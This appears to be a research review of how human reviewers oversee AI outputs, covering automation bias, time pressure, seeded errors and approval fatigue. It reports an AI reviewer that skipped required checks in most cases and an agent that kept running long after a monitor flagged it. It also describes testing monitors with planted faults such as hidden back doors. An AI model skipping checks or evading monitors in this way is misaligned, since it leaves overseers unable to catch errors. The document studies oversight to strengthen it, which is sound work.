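Earlier experiments on time pressure had conflicting results. Rosbach and colleagues cite Rice and co-authors (2008), who found that people relied more on automation when they had to hurry, and Rieger and Manzey (2022), who found that they relied on it less. The pathology results match those of Rice and co-authors, but Rosbach and colleagues conclude that the effect may depend on the task or its setting.

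The effect of time pressure also varied by task in other cited studies. When people predicted students' performance with an AI system's help, a time limit made it harder for them to move away from its suggestions. Time pressure had no significant effect on how strongly an initial figure swayed consumers judging prices. Criminal investigators who were short of time relied more on their existing beliefs than on outside information.

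One likely explanation is that hurried people skip whatever takes the most effort, which differs between tasks. The pathologists could read the AI's number almost at once, but judging the cells took longer, so they saved effort by relying on the number. An investigator who already has a suspect in mind saves effort by ignoring new information. The same may be true of a reviewer who decides before seeing the AI's advice, especially if the AI gives a long explanation.

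*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) used the same experimental design and found that experts followed the AI more readily when it shared their mistakes. Time pressure increased reliance on the AI but weakened this link, which suggests that hurried experts were less selective about which advice they followed. An AI that confirms a mistake is a problem even without a deadline. The paper cites a study of recurring ear infections in which almost no doctor revised a wrong diagnosis after the AI had confirmed it, and these cases made up two-thirds of all the errors. A doctor whose opinion has just been confirmed has little reason to spend extra time questioning it.

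### Heavy workloads and cases the AI does not flag

A ten-second countdown does not closely reproduce the time pressure of a busy day. Each pathologist judged only ten images under the time limit in a round, so the experiment could not show how attention changes after a hundred. Pressure from a queue also differs from a countdown because a reviewer can choose to rush some cases and spend longer on others.

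In *MDEF-AI*, Karraz and Shahin (2026) reviewed 52 publications on AI that supports clinical decisions and proposed a framework for evaluating it. The framework includes workload and time pressure among the conditions that affect how clinicians use AI. They cite research in which even poor recommendations from an AI system influenced clinicians' choice of treatment, and the influence was stronger under a heavy mental load. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's finding about competing tasks. However, Rosbach and colleagues note that automation bias also occurs when people have only one task, perhaps because some outputs are hard to verify, so a lighter workload would not eliminate it.

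Karraz and Shahin are particularly concerned about cases in which the AI raises no alarm. They suggest that clinicians take the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient is well, and that busy clinicians are more likely to stop looking. They have not tested this, but the behaviour they describe resembles the omission errors Skitka measured in the flying task. Such errors are hard to trace because the records show only that a clinician missed something.

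Giving every case more time is a slow way to find these errors. Suppose an AI system examines 10,000 chest X-rays, of which 200 show a nodule. It misses 5% of the nodules, or ten, and raises a false alarm on 5% of the healthy scans, which leaves 9,320 scans without an alert. An extra minute on each of these would take a radiologist about 155 hours and could find at most ten nodules. Spending the extra minute only on the 680 scans with an alert would take about 11 hours, but it could not find any of the ten.

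### When extra minutes help

Time is the limit when reviewers have the evidence they need, know how to use it and are still working when they have to stop. A simple model separates the effect of time from that of knowledge and information:

catch rate = ceiling × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

Here t is the time a reviewer actually spends on a case, and the ceiling is the share of errors the reviewer could correct with unlimited time. The constant τ determines how quickly the reviewer approaches that ceiling. The table assumes τ is two minutes and compares a reviewer who has the full records with one who sees only part of them.

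| Time spent on each case | Full records (ceiling 80%) | Partial records (ceiling 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 12% | 5% |
| 1 minute | 31% | 12% |
| 3 minutes | 62% | 23% |
| 6 minutes | 76% | 29% |
| 12 minutes | 80% | 30% |

For 10,000 outputs with 200 errors, increasing review time from three minutes to six per output adds 500 hours. With that extra time, the reviewer with full records corrects about 28 more errors, and the reviewer with partial records about ten more. Going from six minutes to 12 adds another 1,000 hours, and even the reviewer with full records corrects only about eight more errors. The reviewer with partial records could never correct more than 30% of the errors, but with full records they would correct 62% at three minutes per output.

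These numbers are invented, but real reviewers also make mistakes when they have plenty of time. Flawed advice misled the trained doctors in Pakistan even though they had more than 12 minutes for each case. It also misled some students in the spacecraft experiment who had opened every reading they needed. People in both studies needed a better way to judge the advice, and more time would not necessarily have given them one.

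Reviewers may also not use the time they have. If an organisation allows ten minutes per case and finds in its records that reviewers usually sign after two, allowing 15 will probably change nothing. If most reviewers are still working when the ten minutes run out, more time is more likely to help. The organisation can test this by planting the same errors in reviews with different time limits and comparing how many are caught.

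What managers measure affects how reviewers use their time. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PXDX cases. A reviewer judged on speed has good reason to spend any spare minutes clearing more cases instead of examining each one more carefully.

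## How do reviewers respond when an AI system starts to make errors?

Extra time does little to help reviewers who trust the AI when they should trust themselves, or trust themselves when they should trust the AI. The right amount of trust also changes when a system gets worse. Researchers disagree about how people react to this, and experiments support two different predictions. If people expect machines to be perfect, one visible error should make them abandon the system, or at least override many of its good outputs. If people tend to defer to machines, a system could make many errors before anyone noticed.

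### Losing confidence after seeing errors

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm but accept the same advice from a person. People show it especially after seeing the algorithm make a mistake. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on this tendency. Participants and a statistical model used the same data to predict either how successful business students had been or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. Participants' errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's for the students and almost twice as large for the states.

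In four of the experiments, the researchers randomly assigned people to see how the model's practice forecasts compared with the right answers, how a person's did, both or neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or the person's would determine their pay. The largest experiment had 1,036 participants, who chose between the model's forecasts and their own. *Reproducing the original findings*, a re-analysis of its data, gives the choices in each group.

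| What participants had seen | Participants | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither set of forecasts | 267 | 54% |
| Their own forecasts | 261 | 60% |
| The model's forecasts | 253 | 44% |
| Both | 255 | 42% |

Overall, 57% of the people who had not seen the model perform chose it, compared with 43% of those who had. Poor performance does not explain the drop, because across the five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, and even they tended to choose it less often than people who had not seen it perform. Seeing a person make larger errors did not consistently reduce confidence in that person.

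The effect is real, but it is much weaker than a tendency to abandon a system after one error. More than four in ten people still chose the model after seeing ten of its forecasts, most of which would have been at least slightly wrong. Participants also had to choose before seeing the forecast that would count, whereas a reviewer sees each output and can accept or reject it. They were more like a manager deciding whether to keep or abandon an AI project.

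### The perfect automation schema

One explanation for algorithm aversion is the perfect automation schema, the belief that machines do not err. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* describes it as a common assumption among people who have not yet seen a machine work and know nothing about its capabilities. *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* divides the belief into high expectations and all-or-none thinking, the view that a machine either works or is broken. Researchers have proposed that people who hold the belief more strongly lose more trust when a machine errs.

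Someone who starts with unrealistically high expectations of a machine can reasonably lose much of their trust in it after one error. Suppose they are 95% sure that the machine works, and believe that a working machine errs 1% of the time and a broken one 50% of the time. After a single error, they should think there is a 72% chance that it is broken. Suppose they are equally sure that a colleague is competent, but expect a competent colleague to err 20% of the time and an incompetent one 50% of the time. One error then raises the chance that the colleague is incompetent from 5% to only 12%.

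Many people start with high expectations of automated systems. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes an experiment in which people had to spot camouflaged soldiers in 200 pictures. The researchers told participants that their helper, either a computer or another person, was not perfect. Participants still expected the computer to make only about 14 errors, an accuracy of 93%, while they expected about 46 from a human helper. In the airline task, people with no experience of the model expected it to predict the exact rank of 30 of the 50 states, but it got six right. They expected to get about 17 right themselves and got two.

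However, high expectations do not fully explain algorithm aversion. Dietvorst and colleagues found that every group they asked thought the model more likely than a person to make perfect forecasts, so wanting perfect forecasts would not explain rejecting it. Even among participants who thought the model more likely than themselves to be perfect, the share choosing it fell from 63% to 55% when they had seen it perform.

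Another possible reason is that people expect a machine to repeat its mistakes but a person to improve. Participants rated people as better than the model at learning from mistakes and getting better with practice. In seven preregistered studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that consumers tended to avoid algorithms because they assumed, often wrongly, that algorithms cannot learn from mistakes. The researchers suggest telling people when an algorithm can learn, but this would mislead reviewers if their system only changes when the developer updates it.

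Researchers have more recently questioned whether people still expect AI to be perfect. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, note that evidence for this expectation is contradictory. To investigate, they designed a simulated X-ray task in which they described the same kind of adviser as an AI system, an expert or a novice. Members of the same group have since proposed an alternative. In *Imperfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Manzey and colleagues propose that trust falls after a failure and slowly recovers in the same way for AI and human advisers, but that people trust the AI less throughout. If so, reviewers would start out too suspicious of a good AI system, but one error would not damage its reputation more than a human expert's.

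### Letting people adjust the output

People are much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can change its answers. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same three researchers asked 288 people to predict school students' test scores and told them that a model's predictions were wrong by 17.5 percentile points on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged, but 76% chose it when they could move each prediction by up to 10 points. In a later experiment, the size of the permitted change made little difference. 71% chose to use the model when they could move its predictions by up to 10 points and 68% when they could move them by up to 2, compared with 47% when they could not change them.

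Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the test with a more modern model, which used machine learning to predict bicycle rentals. Of the people who could adjust its predictions by up to 50 bicycles, 73.9% chose to use it, compared with 51.1% of those who could not. Showing people how the model used the weather and time of day made no significant difference. Participants chose before seeing any of the model's errors, so the study confirms that people like having control but doesn't show whether control keeps them using the model after a mistake.

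In an experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, 818 people made ten predictions using a model. Some had to use its answers unchanged, while others could adjust them. Everyone was then told how large their errors had been. Only people who had been unable to adjust the answers became significantly less satisfied with the process and less confident in it. When participants chose a method for the next ten predictions, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the answers opted to use the model unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not.

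People may value control over a model without using it to correct much, which makes that control less useful for oversight. A reviewer who can move a risk score by only two points cannot fix one that is wrong by 40. People who chose to adjust predictions by up to 10 points had an average error of 17.9, about the same as those who left the model alone (18.2). Those who chose to adjust freely had an average error of 20.3. Being able to adjust predictions can keep people using a good model, but these results do not suggest that it helps them notice when a model has gone wrong.

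### Doctors with a failing AI system

Schlicker and colleagues tested the opposite danger, that people would keep following an AI system as it failed. Their 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 doctors in supervised training and 11 experienced doctors. Each classified 40 heart sound recordings as normal or abnormal with recommendations from an AI system. The researchers told them that the system had been 96% accurate in testing, but had edited the recommendations so that accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last ten, they also paired each recording with a picture of a different one, which gave participants another clue that something was wrong.

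Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first set to 58% in the last. All ten of the AI's recommendations in the last set were wrong, so participants caught 58% of the errors in that set. However, from the second set onwards, they did worse with the AI than participants did judging the recordings without it.

After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned the system's decline unprompted, and 18 (37.5%) reported it when the researchers asked whether the system had changed. The researchers did not tell participants the right answers, so the main clue was how often the AI disagreed with them.

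The table shows what such disagreements could reveal, assuming for illustration that a doctor is right 80% of the time without help and that the doctor's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's.

| AI's accuracy | Expected disagreements in ten recordings | Share of disagreements in which the doctor is right |
|---|---|---|
| 96%, as participants heard | 2.2 | 14% |
| 90% | 2.6 | 31% |
| 60% | 4.4 | 73% |
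| 50% | 5.0 | 80% |
| 0% | 8.0 | 100% |

A doctor who believed the 96% figure would have had good reason to defer to the system in most disagreements. The figure was already wrong in the second set, when doctors should usually have kept to their own judgment. But four disagreements in ten cases would not have been alarming, because that many would occur by chance about one time in six even if the system really were 96% accurate. Eight in ten would almost never occur by chance, but doctors could recognise that warning only if they kept track of the disagreements and trusted their own hearing.

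### Why judging first did not help

Cognitive forcing means making reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's answer. This is meant to make them examine the evidence properly and treat the AI's answer as a second opinion rather than a starting point. It should also make disagreements obvious, because reviewers have already committed to an answer.

Schlicker and colleagues randomly assigned half of the participants to judge each recording first and then revise their answer after seeing the AI's recommendation. The others saw the recommendation before they heard the recording. Judging first, a form of cognitive forcing, did not improve accuracy overall. In the last set of recordings, people who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% of those who saw the recommendation first. Only three people in each group mentioned the AI's decline unprompted.

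The evidence that judging first did harm is weak. With 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, a rough 95% range for the 12.5-point gap runs from −2 to 27 points. The difference between the groups changed significantly over the four sets (p = 0.037), but the result needs repeating before anyone concludes that cognitive forcing makes reviewers worse. The experiment does show that people who record an independent answer do not always stick to it when the AI is wrong.

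The researchers suggest that doctors may have begun to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI. Among people who judged cases before seeing the AI's answer, confidence in their initial answers had fallen by the third set, although their accuracy had not. Trust in the AI did not clearly fall until the fourth set. The researchers' tentative explanation is that the AI's advertised accuracy may have led doctors to blame themselves when they disagreed with it.

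Another reason for caution is that participants rated their confidence after every recording but their trust only after every fifth, so each set produced ten confidence ratings and two trust ratings. More ratings make a small decline easier to detect. Over the whole experiment, confidence after seeing the AI's answer fell by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and trust fell by a similar 0.37.

The experiment also had no group whose AI stayed reliable, so the researchers cannot rule out that some participants lost confidence because they were tired, or reported a decline when asked even if there had been none. Everyone went through the four sets in the same order, and the last set combined wrong advice with mismatched sounds and pictures, so the researchers cannot tell which of these caused the results there. Participants judged isolated recordings without seeing a patient, and a real system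 might fail more gradually or unevenly. Doctors in a clinic would have more information to help them notice a failure, but also other work competing for their attention.

Older research on the soldier pictures found that people tended to favour their own answers over the computer's when they judged first. Dzindolet and colleagues report that people who saw the computer's answer before giving their own were wrong 27% of the time when the computer was wrong, compared with 13% when it was right. In related experiments, people answered before seeing the computer's answer, then chose whether their own answers or the computer's would determine a reward. Even among those who had learned that the computer was far more accurate, 81% chose their own.

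Dzindolet and colleagues say the order of the answers mainly explains the switch from too much reliance to too little. But the experiments also asked people to make different decisions. In one, people judged a picture with the computer's answer in front of them, and in the other, they chose whether to rely on themselves or the computer for a reward. People could distrust a computer to replace them and still let its answers influence them.

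### When outcomes contradict the AI

Participants in the heart-sound experiment might have done better if they had learned each patient's true diagnosis. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments that gave similar feedback to a total of 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 invented patients with an invented disease. An AI system had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

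The labels were meaningless. In one experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. In the other, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the drug had no effect. Physicians then rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100 for each kind of patient.

| | Drug that worked | Useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
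| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels when choosing whom to treat, and still believed them after seeing 60 outcomes. They also thought that the useless drug worked. In the experiment with the effective drug, people with more favourable attitudes to AI did not follow the labels significantly more often.

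One reason may be that the labels influenced the outcomes the physicians saw. When the drug worked, physicians gave it to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so about 65% of them would have recovered, compared with about 48% of the others. A physician who compared only these totals would have thought the AI was right. To discover the mistake, physicians had to compare "highly sensitive" patients with the others separately among the treated and the untreated. In a hospital, an AI system that leads doctors to treat some patients more often could likewise appear to have predicted their recovery.

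This cannot be the whole explanation, because 70% of patients with either label recovered whether or not they took the useless drug, and physicians still rated it about 20 points higher for "highly sensitive" patients. In this case, they may have been impressed by the number of patients who recovered after treatment. At the average treatment rates, a physician would have seen about 16 treated patients recover in the "highly sensitive" group and eight in the other.

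Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been sensible. The physicians knew nothing else about the disease, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Nobody told them whether the system had been validated, and they may have assumed it had. Each physician also saw only sixty patients, so the recovery rates they observed among treated patients with the two labels could easily have differed by 20 percentage points, even with identical true rates. But reasonable caution about the labels does not explain why the average rating for a useless drug was so far above zero.

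### Direct feedback on every recommendation

Telling people after each case whether the AI was right is a more direct form of feedback. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) did this with 59 nurses and nine physicians in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*. Each person read 21 invented cases, each with a diagnosis and recommendation written by a language model. In 11 cases, this advice was deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected the advice, then learned whether it had been correct and gained or lost points.

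Participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the correct ones. Their review was better than accepting every recommendation, but they kept accepting much of the wrong advice even though the feedback showed that the system was wrong about half the time.

Their trust did not collapse either, falling by an estimated 0.027 points per case on a seven-point scale, or about half a point over the whole session. The decline appeared in only one of the two sets of cases. This fits poorly with the prediction that visible errors quickly destroy trust. People trusted wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than correct ones, but often accepted the wrong ones anyway.

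The study was a small pilot with participants from a paid online panel, and the researchers did not verify their qualifications. They also counted 50 missing answers as rejections, which may have made participants look slightly more sceptical than they were. Still, the study separates two things that a reviewer needs to know: that a system often errs, which feedback can teach, and which of its outputs are wrong.

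### How the findings fit together

The experiments differed in several ways that could explain their conflicting results.

| Experiment | Could people see the AI's errors? | Accuracy they had heard | Could they do the task alone? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, largest experiment | Yes, from the right answers | No figure | Yes, but less accurately than the model | 43% chose the model after seeing it perform, against 57% otherwise |
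| Schlicker and colleagues | Not directly | 96% | Yes | Corrected 58% of errors when all the advice was wrong |
| Vinas and colleagues | Only by comparing many patients | No figure | No, they had no knowledge of the disease | Continued to believe false labels |
| Choudhury and colleagues | Yes, after every case | No figure | Not tested | Accepted 50% of wrong advice |

People probably have to see an AI's errors before they sharply lose trust in it, since they cannot react to mistakes they have not noticed. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes experiments in which people learned the true answer after each decision and trusted more accurate machines more. But the nurses and physicians in the last experiment also had such feedback and did not abandon the AI, so seeing errors does not always cause a sharp loss of trust.

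Some errors are easier to notice than others. In *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*, pharmacists lost trust when an AI system rejected a bottle that contained the right pills. In a real pharmacy, someone would check that bottle again and find the mistake. If the system approved a bottle with the wrong pills, there might be no second check. Reviewers could therefore lose trust in a cautious system that raises false alarms but keep trusting one that misses dangerous errors.

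People's confidence in their own ability may matter as much as the AI's record. Dzindolet and colleagues propose that people compare how reliable they think the machine is with how reliable they think they are. One of the 2015 experiments supports this. When the researchers paid people for any forecast within 20 percentile points of the truth, instead of within five, people became more confident in their own forecasts and chose the model less often. Their confidence in the model did not change. If this explanation is right, the doctors in the heart-sound experiment could have kept a false belief in the AI because they had started to doubt themselves, even though they could do the task.

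The advertised accuracy is a plausible reason for that doubt, but none of these four groups of researchers varied it. Researchers could repeat the heart-sound experiment, telling some doctors that the AI was 96% accurate and others that nobody had tested it on their patients. Half of each group would learn the right answer after every recording. If the advertised figure was the main problem, doctors who were not given it should override more of the bad advice, even without feedback.

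## Which changes make oversight programmes work better?

Critics and defenders of human review agree that it often fails, so they disagree mainly about how much it improves with proper support. Researchers have made several attempts to find out whether organisations can fix it. An advertised accuracy of 96% may have led doctors to trust a failing AI system, but in one trial, researchers in Pakistan tried using an accuracy figure as a warning.

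The main proposals address different causes of failure.

| Change | How it could help | Cause of failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Warning signals | Show reviewers which outputs are most likely to be wrong | Lack of training, and urgency |
| Seeded errors | Give reviewers practice and show how many errors they catch | Lack of training |
| Checks on reviewers' decisions | Show leaders how many errors get through | Expectation of perfection |
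| Better-designed work | Keep reviewers attentive and tell them what counts as an error | Lack of training |
| Routing | Send people fewer cases, so that they have longer for each | Urgency |

### Warning signals

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial of 72 physicians, all trained in using language models. They worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had added serious errors to three of these. One group saw only the recommendations, while the second also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

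If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it was about 15 points in each. In the same team's earlier trial, flawed advice lowered trained doctors' scores by roughly 28 points per flawed case, so the warnings may have prevented about half of the harm. This comparison is loose because the earlier trial used different doctors and an older model. The score also averages all six cases, so it does not separate errors the doctors caught from sound advice they wrongly rejected. The same doctors received both warnings, so it is unclear whether the general accuracy figure or the traffic light helped more. Still, the trial suggests that changing the software can help reviewers who have already had a course.

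Three language models set the colour of the light by rating their confidence in each recommendation. The light turned red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests, and green only if all three were 100% confident. Otherwise it was orange. According to the trial's registration, the three were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so the model behind ChatGPT's advice helped to rate it. This may have mattered little in the trial, where GPT-5.1 was rating errors that the researchers had written. In a hospital, it would be rating its own errors, and might be as confident in them as when it made them.

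Reviewers who use such a signal come to depend on the models behind it. Suppose doctors catch 40% of errors without a signal. With one, they catch 80% of the errors it flags but only 20% of the rest, because the lack of a warning reassures them. If the signal flags 80% of errors, the doctors catch 68% overall. If it flags only 20%, they catch 32% and would do better without it. In this example, the signal has to flag more than a third of the errors to help.

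Averaging several models helps if they miss different errors. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test with 100 errors planted in psychology papers. The errors that different models caught had surprisingly little correlation. But models can also miss the same errors. Fox and colleagues found that AI models that judge clinical notes were particularly poor at noticing missing information. None of the five kinds of remedy the researchers tried, including extra votes and different prompts, made the models usable for finding omissions in a single note.

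People do not seem to share the models' particular weakness at catching omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a study of AI-drafted messages to patients in which physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, though only a quarter to a third of each. A reviewer who stops looking for missing information because the light is green would therefore be relying on the models where they are weakest.

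### Seeded errors

Airports have used seeded errors for decades. As a security officer checks X-ray images of bags, software occasionally adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to one of them. An officer who sees a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the software added it. If it did, the officer checks the bag again without the false image. The software also records every false threat the officer misses. Under EU rules, officers who miss too many must take further training and pass a test before they return to screening.

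The method compensates for the rarity of real threats. People detect fewer targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. They also raise fewer false alarms and decide faster that an image is clear. In signal detection terms, they need more evidence before reporting a threat. Seeded errors make targets more common, and the feedback gives reviewers practice they would otherwise lack.

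Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, studied how many false threats an officer must see before their score is reliable. They used data on about 1.2 million false threats shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years, where the software added one to 2.9% of bags. About 100 false threats per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between officers and the rest was chance. Decisions with consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, call for a reliability of at least 0.8, which took 214 false threats on average.

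The scores also predicted how officers did when testers tried to smuggle real weapons and dummy bombs through the checkpoint. Officers caught 79% of these items. Officers whose scores on false threats were one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of catching a smuggled item. But officers did better on false threats than on smuggled items, so a score of 90% does not mean an officer would catch 90% of real weapons.

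One reason may be that some false threats are easy to recognise. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 officers to rate 600 of these images. About a third looked unrealistic, either because the software had placed the item badly or because no attacker would hide a weapon there. This was true of 65% of images of loose items in a tray but 8% of images of bags. Officers could learn to look for signs of editing instead of weapons. An organisation that seeds errors into AI outputs could reduce this risk by reusing mistakes its own system has made.

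The airport study shows that seeded errors can measure performance, but not that they improve it. Average scores rose over the four years, but officers may have gained experience or come to recognise the images, and the study had no comparison group that worked without false threats. The system also did not measure false alarms, so an officer who suspected every bag would have scored perfectly.

Researchers have begun to use the same method to test people who review AI. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and disagreed with 44% of the planted errors, but also with 10% of the correct ratings. They noticed 55% of the largest errors and 29% of the smallest. This was a single experiment, however, whereas airports plant errors in everyday work.

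AI developers seem to have done less to test their own staff. Automated monitors check most of what AI agents do inside these companies and pass a few cases to people, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety research organisation Apollo Research. Apollo has planted faults in agents' work to see what monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI miss, but no developer has published such a test of the people who review the cases passed on. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting faults, such as a code change with a hidden back door, across all agent activity and reporting the share that gets past both the monitors and the people. They expect such tests to overstate performance, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

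Seeded errors may also give reviewers a reason to check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI reviewer checked AI-written drafts against company accounts. According to its instructions, a full check took 27 minutes and a missed error wasted ten hours, so checking everything was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong. When told that the rate was 2%, the reviewer checked nothing in three cases out of four. An employee weighing the same times could reach the same conclusion, although the experiment did not involve people. If the employer seeded errors into another 3% of drafts, bringing the total to 5%, and treated missing a seeded error as seriously as missing a real one, a full check would become worthwhile.

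Seeding errors takes more careful planning in an office than in an airport. A reviewer who checks 50 outputs a day, one of them with a seeded error, would take about five months to see 100 seeded errors. The organisation also has to remove each one before anyone pays a false insurance claim or arranges treatment for an invented patient.

### Measuring whether reviewers are right

Seeded errors test reviewers only on mistakes that somebody thought to plant. An organisation has to check reviewers' real decisions to learn about other mistakes, and the figures that are easiest to collect do not measure whether those decisions were right.

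*The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment* (McLeod, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studied ten auditors at Headway, an American company with a network of mental health providers. The auditors, all licensed therapists, check whether notes from patients' first appointments meet 13 criteria, such as recording any history of self-harm. From August 2025, the company showed them an AI system's verdict on each criterion, with an explanation. The researchers compared 9,711 notes audited in the four months before this change with 2,677 audited in the two months after.

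The average time per note fell from 8.77 to 8.06 minutes. The share of criteria that auditors passed rose by about 2% overall, but pass rates for individual criteria rose or fell by up to 35%. Auditors passed more notes on trauma history and fewer on treatment planning, and on both criteria they agreed with the AI almost every time.

These figures don't show whether oversight got better or worse. Clinicians may mention a patient's trauma in several parts of a note, so the AI could have helped auditors find mentions they used to overlook. The auditors could also have stopped looking and accepted the AI's verdict. Either change would make overrides rarer and reviews faster.

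The before-and-after design cannot show that the AI caused the changes. Clinicians may have written better notes in the later months, or the company may have changed its instructions. Auditors may have examined the AI's verdicts more closely than usual because the verdicts were new. Randomly choosing which notes came with an AI verdict would have dealt with most of these problems, but it would not have shown whether the auditors' decisions became more accurate, because nobody had independently established the right answers.

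McLeod and colleagues recommend that independent experts judge the cases in which auditors and the AI disagree, without knowing which answer came from the AI. An organisation should also include some cases in which they agree, because checking only disagreements misses the wrong outputs that reviewers accepted. For example, if reviewers override 300 of 10,000 outputs, a second reviewer could judge all 300 overrides and a random 2,000 of the 9,700 accepted outputs, without seeing the AI's answer or the first reviewer's decision.

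| | Outputs | Second reviews | AI errors found | Estimated AI errors in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overridden | 300 | 300 | 120 | 120 |
| Accepted | 9,700 | 2,000 | 20 | 97 |

The first reviewers corrected about 120 of 217 errors, a catch rate of 55%. They also overrode 180 correct outputs, or 1.8% of the total. With a sample of 2,000 accepted outputs, the true catch rate probably lies between 45% and 67%. With only 200, of which two were wrong, the range would be 26% to 91%, too wide to be useful. The second reviewer can also be wrong, so difficult cases may need a panel.

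Sometimes the right answer becomes known later, as when a biopsy confirms or contradicts a scan. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI developers record what kind of human review each AI output received, then track any defects found later, their severity and how long they took to find. This takes less work than reviewing everything twice, but it can take months, and people find defects only where they look. Some decisions also prevent the evidence from appearing. For example, a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it.

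When a system acts on its own, how quickly someone stops the harm matters more than how long the review takes. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Judged only by how quickly the review started, this response would have looked excellent, but the agent's run didn't end for another two and a half hours.

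### Making the work worth doing

Reviewers who know how to find errors can still lose interest. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues gave people with expertise in computer science or psychology 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 exam answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak and concentrate on borderline grades.

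Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. An AI learning assistant helped 159 students with exercises, and each tutor had to read at least five of its conversations a week and comment on its behaviour. The tutors had enough freedom and could manage the workload, but they found the task repetitive, were unsure what they were supposed to achieve and did not know whether their comments changed anything. One tutor noticed that they had treated the same behaviour as a problem in one conversation and as a good thing in another.

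After two months the researchers changed the software. Tutors most valued a filter for choosing which conversations to read and a page for sharing interesting ones with each other. They used a feature for saving conversations for later less often. The researchers also revised the assistant's instructions once, using the tutors' comments. This helped tutors see a purpose in the work, but they still doubted that their later comments mattered.

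Tutors could not apply a common standard until the teaching staff decided how the assistant should behave, a problem unrelated to the software. Without a common standard, nobody can calculate a catch rate either, because that requires agreement on what counts as an error.

The study shows what tutors found discouraging, but it did not measure how many of the assistant's mistakes they caught, so it cannot show whether improving the job improves their reviewing. They used the new software for only about three weeks, and there was no comparison group. The popular filter could make oversight worse, because if tutors choose the most interesting conversations, nobody may read the dull ones. An organisation would need to assign some conversations at random to learn how the system usually behaves.

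### Sending people fewer cases

Makers of coding agents have unusually detailed data on what happens when software asks people for approval too often. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask before running most commands or changing files. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* names approval fatigue as a problem, though the 97% figure alone does not prove carelessness, since most requests were probably harmless.

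Stronger evidence comes from a test that planted disguised dangerous commands. Testers blocked them in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%), according to the developer site Hyrax, while an AI classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. People blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Yet users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude proposed before starting work, so they apparently do exercise judgement when approval requests are less frequent and cover something larger.

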